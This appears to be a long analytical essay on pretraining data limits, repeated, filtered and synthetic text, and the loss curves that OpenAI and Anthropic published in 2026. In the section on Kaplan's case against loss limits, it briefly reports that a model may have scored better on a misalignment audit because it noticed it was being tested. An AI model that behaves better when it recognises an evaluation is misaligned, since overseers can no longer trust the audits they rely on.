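The paper reached a wide audience through an episode of Computerphile, a video channel about computer science. The channel wrote in the episode's description that the paper "suggests diminishing returns from larger and larger generative AI models". In a forum thread about the video, one participant concluded that current generative models had peaked and were a dead end.

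"Diminishing returns" is a fair description if it refers to examples of a concept. The phrase "larger models" is less accurate, because the paper's main variable is the number of training examples, and the paper lists the effect of model size as an open question. In the paper's results, larger models trained on the same LAION-2B data did much better on rare concepts. The smallest scored 44.2% on *Let It Wag!* and the largest scored 63.5%.

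The claim of a peak doesn't follow, because on a logarithmic curve each tenfold increase in data adds as many points as the last until the score nears its ceiling. Progress would stall if nobody could supply or afford the next tenfold increase, but the study did not examine the supply of data. The team also did not test chatbots, reasoning or post-training. Their slides end with a list of open questions, including "Where do our results leave us with respect to scaling laws?"

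The paper gives good reason to doubt that a bigger crawl of the same web is an efficient way to teach a model about rare things. A company whose product has to recognise uncommon aircraft or diseases would probably make better use of its money by collecting a few thousand pictures of them than by adding another billion random ones.

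## What counts as more data: new, repeated, filtered and synthetic

Developers who want more training data can look for new text, train on the old text again, change how much of a web crawl they keep, or generate text with a model. People call all of these "more data", although filtering leaves fewer tokens. Premise 3, that developers can get enough useful data, depends on how useful a token from each source is.

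### New text and how much is left

In its latest estimate of the supply, from June 2024, Epoch AI put the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, *Will we run out of data?*). Three hundred trillion tokens is roughly 50 times what Olmo 3's developers used in the main part of pretraining. The estimate leaves out text too poor to train on and allows for training on good text more than once. If the trends at the time continued, developers would be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

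The same group had earlier expected a shortage sooner. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Such forecasts depend heavily on what counts as high quality. In Communications of the ACM's *Data Quality May Be All You Need*, Niklas Muennighoff, who studies training with limited data, gave one common definition as research papers (about 1 trillion tokens) and books (about 1.8 trillion). Llama 3's developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, far more than those two sources combined.

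The date when text runs out also depends on how many tokens developers use per model parameter. The full version of *Will we run out of data?* puts the point of exhaustion at about 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens and 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which matches the balanced ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) base one projection on 600 tokens per parameter, following the model DeepSeek V4. At that ratio the model is much smaller, and a run would get through the same text with 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations. Mohri and colleagues put the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If compute grows fivefold a year from there, a developer would exhaust the stock in nearly three years at 20 tokens per parameter and in about nine months at 600.

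Yang Hongxia, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and founder of an AI company, told a forum in September 2026 that no publicly crawlable text is left. She said this is why people talk less about scaling laws, and that the laws had not failed. The report of her talk on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *杨红霞：为什么“AI大力出奇迹”失效？* (2026), gives no supporting figures.

Newly written text will not close the gap. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Private text might help more. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* notes that AI firms now work with their business clients' private data, which the estimate of public text leaves out. One of its examples, a feature that connects ChatGPT to a company's files, is closer to a search tool than to pretraining.

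### Several passes over the same text

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues proposed converting repeated text into "effective data", the amount of new text that would do the same good. Their formula, which *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* sets out, is

effective data = U × (1 + R × (1 − e^(−r/R)))

where U is the number of different tokens, r is the number of extra passes and R is a fitted constant. The first repeat is worth almost as much as new text, and later ones are worth less and less. However many passes the model makes, the total stays below U × (1 + R). Their practical advice was that up to about four passes are nearly as good as new text.

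According to this formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful, which is wrong. A team at Cornell, whose work *Prescriptive Scaling Laws* describes, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, making up to 16 passes over web text. They added an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/(U(1 + r))ᵇ + P × rᵈ × (N/Uᶜ)ᵏ

The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were new, and the last term is the penalty for repeating them. The team's fitted value of d is about 1.7, so each extra pass does more damage than the one before. The penalty also grows with the size of the model and shrinks with the amount of unique text.

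The next table applies the team's constants to a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million tokens of text. The effective-data column uses R = 7.75, which the team fitted to the same runs.

| Passes | Loss if all the text were new | Loss by the effective-data formula | Loss with the overfitting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 3.27 | 3.32 | 3.30 |
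| 8 | 3.07 | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| 12 | 2.98 | 3.11 | 3.27 |
| 16 | 2.92 | 3.08 | 3.41 |

Training on the same text twice is almost as good as training once on twice as much text. After about eight passes, the loss starts to rise, and a model trained for 16 passes is slightly worse than one trained for three, despite using more than five times as much compute. The overfitting formula explained 99% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula.

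The penalty changes how a developer should spend compute on a small corpus. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the plain Chinchilla formula gives a 700-million-parameter model and ten passes over the data. The new formula gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The team trained both models, and the larger one had a lower perplexity, 17.7 compared with 20.4.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text relative to new text. For each run with repeats, they looked up how much more new text would have given the same loss in a single pass, then divided that amount by the number of repeated tokens. On the second pass, a token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after four or five passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes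 at 300. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss than the single pass.

Their results also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate repetition. When the amount of text was fixed, the best number of passes through it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number barely changed. A developer whose models keep growing while the web does not is in the first situation, where larger models can make less use of repeated text.

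Repeating all the data evenly is safer than repeating a small part of it. In a 2022 Anthropic experiment described in Communications of the ACM, repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times left a model about as accurate as one with half its capacity. Such repetition also happens by accident. One 60-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in a commonly used training set. Chai and Xiong found that replaying each chunk of text several times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats over the training run, could raise the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

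Better training methods can get more out of the same text. Kim and colleagues studied how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. The usual recipe got no lower than 3.75. With strong weight decay, the estimated limit was 3.43. They also tried ensembling, which means training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. With ever more and larger models, the estimated limit was 3.17. The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that loss.

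That figure is for an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble the team trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and it was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much data. Running several models for every answer takes a lot of compute, so the team also trained a single model of 300 million parameters partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight models of that size. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

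The team's runs went up to 1.6 billion tokens. The fitted exponents were nearly the same for every recipe, so the saving looks like a constant factor that doesn't change how quickly returns diminish. If compute grows fourfold a year, and model size and training data grow in proportion, the text needed doubles each year. A fivefold saving would then postpone a shortage by a little over two years, if it holds for corpora thousands of times larger.

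### Keeping the best of the crawl or all of it

Raw web crawls contain a lot of spam, boilerplate and duplicated text, so developers usually discard most of what they collect. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filtered collection, keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That leaves 3.8 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the 20 trillion that a balanced model with a trillion parameters would need.

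In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tested how much improvements in data have contributed to progress by combining old and new data with old and new training methods. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained different combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations each. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections ran from OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to pick out useful pages. They compared the models by their average score on ten benchmarks, because loss would not have been a fair measure with such different training data.

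At the largest budget, moving from the 2019 to the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold. Moving from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, and the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores.

The larger size of the newer collections probably explains little of the 12-fold gain. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10¹⁹ operations uses about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText already had about 9 billion. If the runs were anywhere near that ratio, the models had enough text in every year, and the improvement came from choosing better text.

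The experiment was small. Its largest runs used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and the tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models mattered less. Many changes to model design were meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, and a test on small models cannot show that benefit. They also suspect that careful data selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare.

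Mohri and colleagues found good evidence for that suspicion. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The mildest filter kept half of the sample and the strictest, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version for as long as more training helped, including many passes over the same text, and measured loss on three other collections.

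For a model with 15 million parameters, most of the filtered versions gave better results than the unfiltered sample, however long the training lasted. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample was better after enough training. The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, so the team enlarged that version to 100 million, but the unfiltered sample was still better.

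The team then deliberately added junk to the training data, either random strings of letters or real web pages with their words shuffled. Both hurt small models. The harm from random strings mostly disappeared as the models grew. The model with 330 million parameters did better with the shuffled pages than without them once it had trained on about 11 billion tokens in total, except in the run with the largest dose. The team suggests that a model with enough capacity can learn something from a shuffled page because words like "France" and "Paris" still appear together on it. They do not expect the same tolerance for false statements, because a model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will probably learn it.

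These results do not contradict those of Patel and Han, because the two experiments limited different resources. Patel and Han fixed the compute, so every poor page took the place of a better one. Mohri and colleagues fixed the pool of text and let compute grow, so discarding a page meant repeating the remaining ones more often.

Today's developers are still closer to the first situation. For models with a billion parameters, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb, a moderately filtered version, after about one pass when the pool had 670 million tokens, about three passes with 2 billion, and about ten with 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this trend to a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens and estimated that dropping the filter would start to improve results at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the largest current training runs. That pool is 24,000 times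 larger than any they tested, so the exact figure is very uncertain.

A larger comparison confirms that the best dataset depends on the compute budget. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) made 23 versions of Common Crawl text by filtering, removing duplicates and rewriting, then trained over 2,000 models on them, with up to 8 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. The fitted loss curves often crossed, so a dataset that gave the lowest loss in small runs could fall behind in larger ones. Changing the data altered the curves' exponents as well as their constants. The compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, often treated as fixed, differed by up to 182-fold between datasets at the scale of Llama 3.1's largest model.

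Removing exact duplicates left 83% of the text and, by the team's estimate, cut the compute needed to reach a given loss a hundredfold. The team got the hundredfold figure by extending curves well beyond its training runs. The curve for the deduplicated text has an irreducible loss of only 0.05, compared with about 1.8 in Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla data. A value as low as 0.05 would mean that text is almost perfectly predictable. It is believable that deduplication saves compute, since training on a duplicate uses compute and adds little, but the hundredfold figure is probably wrong.

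### Text written by models

Synthetic text can be a reworded version of an existing page or something a model writes from scratch. In a study at Meta, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds. They trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on unfiltered web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. To make the synthetic text, a language model rewrote web pages in a clear, encyclopedic style or as questions and answers, and wrote textbook chapters on topics drawn from the web.

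Rewritten pages alone were no better than the web pages. A mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary text was much better, and at larger data budgets it reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Textbooks alone were clearly worse than web text, but a mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens. Among the mixtures the team tried, the best share of synthetic text settled at around 30%. Pages rewritten by a model with 70 billion parameters were no more useful than those rewritten by a model with 8 billion.

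The comparison probably makes synthetic text look slightly better than it is, because the web text was unfiltered and rewriting removes some of the defects that a filter would. Kang and colleagues also judged the results by loss and did not check whether the rewritten pages were accurate. Ardalani and colleagues likewise found that mixtures beat either kind alone, but their study is weak confirmation because many of the same people worked on both.

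Microsoft had more success with textbooks. According to Communications of the ACM, Microsoft's small programming model Phi-1 trained on 7 billion tokens, partly textbook extracts written by GPT-3.5, and beat models ten times its size, with one exception. Phi-1 had to write code in one programming language, whereas Kang and colleagues tested how well their models predicted many kinds of English text. A narrow, well-explained corpus may suit coding in one language much better than predicting varied text.

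The usual worry about synthetic text is model collapse, in which models get worse as each generation trains on the output of the one before. Suppose a model has learned exactly how often a word appears in real text, once in every 1,000 words, and writes 1,000 words to train its successor. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the word never appears in them. If it is missing, the successor never learns it and no later generation can bring it back. Rare things, which models already struggle with, disappear first.

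Real text prevents this by restoring the lost words. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic text, and that keeping a high enough share of real data is critical. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) describes retraining a GPT-2 model over several generations. When each new batch of synthetic text was added to all the earlier data, the model neither improved nor got much worse. When three quarters of each generation's training text was new and real, the model improved. However, the amount of real text also grew with each generation, which alone may explain the improvement.

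One round of synthetic training is much less risky than many rounds. Kang and colleagues saw no degradation from rewritten text, but they did see some of the predicted pattern with synthetic textbooks. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. The new model had a lower loss than the first. The generated text added no outside knowledge, so the gain came from better use of the original corpus.

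Small tests of mixing real and synthetic text may not predict results at larger scales well. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) reports that models trained on such mixtures go through three phases as they scale, with breaks between the phases as the models move from common to rare knowledge. A curve fitted within one phase could therefore fail to predict results in the next.

Synthetic text does not remove the limit on supply. If the best mixture is 30% synthetic, 300 trillion tokens of human writing would support a training set of about 430 trillion, or 43% more. The larger benefit is that a mixture may need far fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they point out that if its benefits are limited, the main source of pretraining progress will stall.

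"More data alone" can therefore refer to quantity or to quality, and the answer on premise 3 is different for each. Public text, reused for a handful of passes, can probably support a few more years of growth in quantity at the present pace. Quality may have more room to improve, but no formula predicts its value the way the Chinchilla formula does for quantity, and the best dataset changes with the size of the training run. Producing better data also takes classifiers, rewriting models and many test runs, so the resulting gains can hardly be credited to data alone.

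## The leading laboratories' own loss measurements, 2022 to 2026

Most experiments on scaling use models far smaller than the ones companies sell. For a long time, outsiders could judge the largest models only from press reports and the finished products. In November 2024, several news outlets reported that the newest pretraining runs at the leading laboratories had produced smaller gains than their developers had hoped. The reports centred on an OpenAI model code-named Orion, which the company released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

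When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, many users were disappointed. Two months earlier, the company had released the full version of its reasoning model o1, which did better on hard tests. Many people concluded that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile. Near the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published loss figures that help check this conclusion.

### OpenAI's models on a fixed set of code

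On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, to support his proposal that developers use loss in shared safety standards. OpenAI measured all the models on the same held-out code. The figures below come from overfeed.news's digest of the announcement, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and from an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

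| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the probability that a model typically assigned to the correct next token. This probability was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and still about 41% for o3 two years later. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 47%.

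Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, fitted two joined straight lines to the released models' losses. On their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR now puts the speedup at about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

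The ratio is high partly because the line fitted to the pre-2026 data is so flat. That line combines a fast early fall with a long period of little change. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08 in about a year, which is half the 2026 pace. Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Averaged over the whole period from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.05 a year.

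GPT-4.5 was an exception to the standstill. Its loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, so the larger run did improve prediction. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, a much later model, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's loss is therefore no evidence that scaling had stopped working, though the people who called the model a disappointing product had a point.

Pachocki also links particular losses to particular abilities. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months at the 2026 pace, or in about a year and a half at the earlier pace. Premise 2 requires predicting which abilities will appear at which loss, but so far the link has been made in hindsight. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody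 had made such predictions.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own series. Its author is Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper on scaling laws and is now the company's chief science officer. 机器之心 reports these losses from the charts in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
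| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

机器之心 dates the launch of Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic's own announcement is dated 9 November. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company used its own data and units.

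Anthropic's curve has a weaker bend than OpenAI's. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, released in November, it fell by 0.022 a year, almost the same rate. From Mythos Preview to the internal model of the same month, it fell by 0.043 a year. These averages use only the end points and skip the models between February 2025 and April 2026, so the bend may have come earlier. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had barely changed.

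According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far less. These include models that were the most capable at their release. Mohri and colleagues put the largest pretraining runs at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times McCandlish's upper figure. Kaplan says better algorithms have contributed so much that a run's total compute is now a much weaker indicator of a model's ability than its loss. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

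The disclosure does not include how much text the models were trained on. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 18 trillion tokens, not much more than the 15 trillion used for Llama 3. At 600 tokens per parameter, the same number of operations is enough for 100 trillion tokens, a third of Epoch AI's estimate of all public text written by people.

### GPT-4o and o3

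During the standstill in OpenAI's loss, its models improved enormously. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts a number on this. Epoch AI calculates the index from many benchmarks by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, so that even models that took different tests get comparable scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the method for a similar index of mathematical ability. A model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

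1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, a model one unit better is right 73% of the time, and one two units better 88%. The published scale then gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

Anthropic's own version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and the two versions are not directly comparable, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organisation. The next table shows both versions' scores beside the loss. The public scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

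| Model | Loss | Anthropic's version | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by only 0.002, whatever text OpenAI added, while the score rose by 22 points on Anthropic's version and 18 on the public one. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the public score rose by 10 points while the loss fell by nearly 0.09. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. As Pachocki notes, reasoning before answering also makes a difference that the loss doesn't measure, because it doesn't help predict the next token in a fixed text.

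GPT-4.5's results show that pretraining still mattered. The model scored 9 points more than GPT-4o on the public index, with a loss 0.028 lower. But o1, which came out earlier, had already gained 14 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. For about two years, OpenAI seems to have gained more from post-training than from better prediction, and more pretraining data does not account for all of its chatbots' improvement in that period.

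The score gain that accompanies a given drop in loss varies even among Anthropic's recent models. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and Anthropic's index rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011, about five times as much, but the index rose by 4.8 points.

To measure how much progress happens outside the loss, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, collected 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Their sizes ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each one's pretrained version on text newer than any of the models' training data, corrected for tokenizers, and fitted a formula of the form

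ECI = constant + b × loss + c × release date

The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. With the loss held constant, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year in the same period, so about half of that progress (52%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would have occurred even at a constant loss.

The interval is wide because the sample has only 19 models, and Ivanov doubts whether the figure applies to OpenAI or Anthropic. Release date is also a proxy for everything besides loss that changed over time, including how much a model writes before it answers. But his estimate fits the pattern in the table, and it leaves a substantial role for pretraining.

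### Kaplan's case against loss as a limit

Pachocki wants developers to set themselves shared limits on loss and other measures, and to cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. According to 机器之心, he argues for using loss because it summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and does not hit a ceiling as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

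Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One comes from the gap between GPT-4o and o3. A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. He thinks a model with low loss is certain to have a given level of ability, but a model with high loss may have it too. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on its index.

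Another drawback is that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business. 机器之心 lists some of Kaplan's examples. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test data diverge from that of the training data. The finished model might be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. To make a model score badly on benchmarks, the company would have to make the product worse or lie. The same choices can also change the loss unintentionally, which matters when interpreting any loss curve that spans several generations of models.

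Kaplan's remaining worry is that limiting pretraining alone would push companies to train smaller models with far more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic ran an automated audit on four models that had gone through post-training together. Scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. Four models from one company are also weak evidence for a general rule.

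These arguments are about regulation, and a person can accept Pachocki's figures while rejecting all of his limits. The objection about GPT-4o and o3 is the important one for premise 2 because it concerns finished models.

### The index sped up two years before the loss

Loss and ability did not speed up together, as they would have if loss determined ability. In Epoch AI's data up to late 2025, the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, with the acceleration starting in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. The loss began its steep fall in 2026, but according to METR, the ECI trend did not change with it.

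Epoch AI examined the 2024 acceleration more closely in April 2026. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to four measures of ability. They also fitted each curve to earlier models alone and checked how well it predicted later ones. On three of the measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning-model line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

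All three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Only about a year of WeirdML data predates the reasoning models, so a change could have gone undetected. Even so, the speed-up may be smaller for work that is hard to check automatically. The index also has no natural unit, because the size of a point depends on the formula that converts test results into ability.

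In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024 on the forum LessWrong, a pseudonymous writer splits the trend by company and argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's best scores did not start rising faster until late 2025, when they also reached about twice their earlier rate. Anthropic has since caught up, because it had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up.

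nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which had the same effect at OpenAI earlier, in 2024. Some people instead attribute it to the AI coding agents that now help Anthropic's researchers. nostalgebraist argues that nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, which were too weak at the time, and that each company doubled its pace only once. If agents had added a second acceleration to the first, at least one company should by now be improving at about four times its original rate.

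dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, offers a mixed explanation for Anthropic. Redrawing METR's chart of the company's internal scores in several ways, this writer found that the points fit a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The jump would be an effect of size, and the steeper slope could come from using the models in research. METR had argued against a jump alone, and dprkay accepts that. Both readings rest on few and noisy points, and METR could publish little of the data behind its chart.

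A research note that METR published on 5 December examines why OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026 while the index did not. According to Techkoll's account of the note, models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, such as a longer chain of reasoning. Progress in the second skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly moves. Models can write as much as they need on both the ECI and METR's own capability index, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used in their November evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If OpenAI's progress came mainly from better use of long outputs until 2025 and more from better prediction in 2026, total capability could keep rising at a steady rate.

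In a hypothetical example, a company might gain 16 index points a year in each of two periods. In the first, 14 points come from reasoning and 2 from lower loss. In the second, 6 come from reasoning and 10 from lower loss. The index rises in a straight line, but the loss curve bends sharply.

METR presents this as a possible explanation, in a format that gets less review than its full reports. It fits the scores of GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and could be tested by making models answer immediately. If it is right, the trend in their scores should then show a bend in 2026, because only better prediction would raise them. Without such a test, the steady index could equally reflect benchmarks that measure the newest abilities poorly.

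### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

The bend could be an artefact. Toby Ord raised this worry when the chart appeared, and Mowshowitz considers it possible but unlikely. OpenAI admits that the test set is small, which makes each loss less certain. But every model was tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard passage would shift all the losses in the same direction. Noise would be unlikely to produce a large fall within a single year.

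The tokenizer is a more serious problem for the flat part of the curve. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the same total error is averaged over fewer tokens, and GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to about 0.86 on the old scale. The chart would then hide a real improvement of 0.05 over GPT-4. Loss may therefore have fallen more during the flat period than the chart shows, which would inflate METR's ratio. But a tokenizer change made in 2024 cannot explain a fall that began in 2026.

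Ord also objected that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so a test on code would exaggerate their progress. Ivanov's results count somewhat against this. He measured the loss of open models on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material, and got nearly the same result on all three, but none of those models comes from the series in question. If Ord is right, the fall in loss is still real, but it comes from a different mix of training data and would be smaller on other text. Raschka expects some future gains to come from adjusting that mix, including how much code it contains.

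Anthropic's curve is based on different data and also seems to steepen in 2026, which is further evidence that the change was real. But it bends only slightly, so the sevenfold speed-up looks specific to OpenAI.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains that peculiarity by a backlog. On this account, OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI would have solved its problems with large runs, applied all the improvements it had accumulated, and then enlarged its runs several times in quick succession with computing power it already had. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, which fits the five or six months that gw puts between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra.

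gw does not claim to know that this is true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. It deserves that status. It accounts for the date of the bend, the long standstill before it and the milder curve at Anthropic, which had no comparable pause. The average fall of 0.05 a year since 2022 also looks much less dramatic than the 2026 pace. The weak point is that much of the evidence consists of an executive's remark and of what people in the industry generally believe.

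The most consequential explanation is that AI systems have started to speed up pretraining research. The new figures make Mowshowitz more confident that progress is accelerating and will continue to accelerate. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, and Lorica adds that he expects AI to contribute to it. But that forecast does not explain a bend in February 2026, and if Spud really contained two years of research, much of that work was done when AI agents were much weaker.

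If a backlog of old ideas and spare computing power explains the fall in OpenAI's loss, the loss should fall more slowly once the company has used them up. If AI-assisted research is the cause, the loss should keep falling at the 2026 rate or faster. The unreleased model at 0.732 isn't enough to show which explanation is right, because it dates from the same month as GPT-6.2 Astra and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much more compute it took. Both explanations could also be partly right.

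### Loss plotted against dates

Both companies plot loss against time, and neither gives the number of training tokens or parameters for each point. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. Larger runs with unchanged methods would then stay on one smooth curve, and better methods or better data would push the points below it. To address premise 1, a chart would need tokens on the horizontal axis and model size held constant. Neither company's figures contain a series of models suitable for such a chart, because the developers changed the data, model, compute and training method together from one generation to the next.

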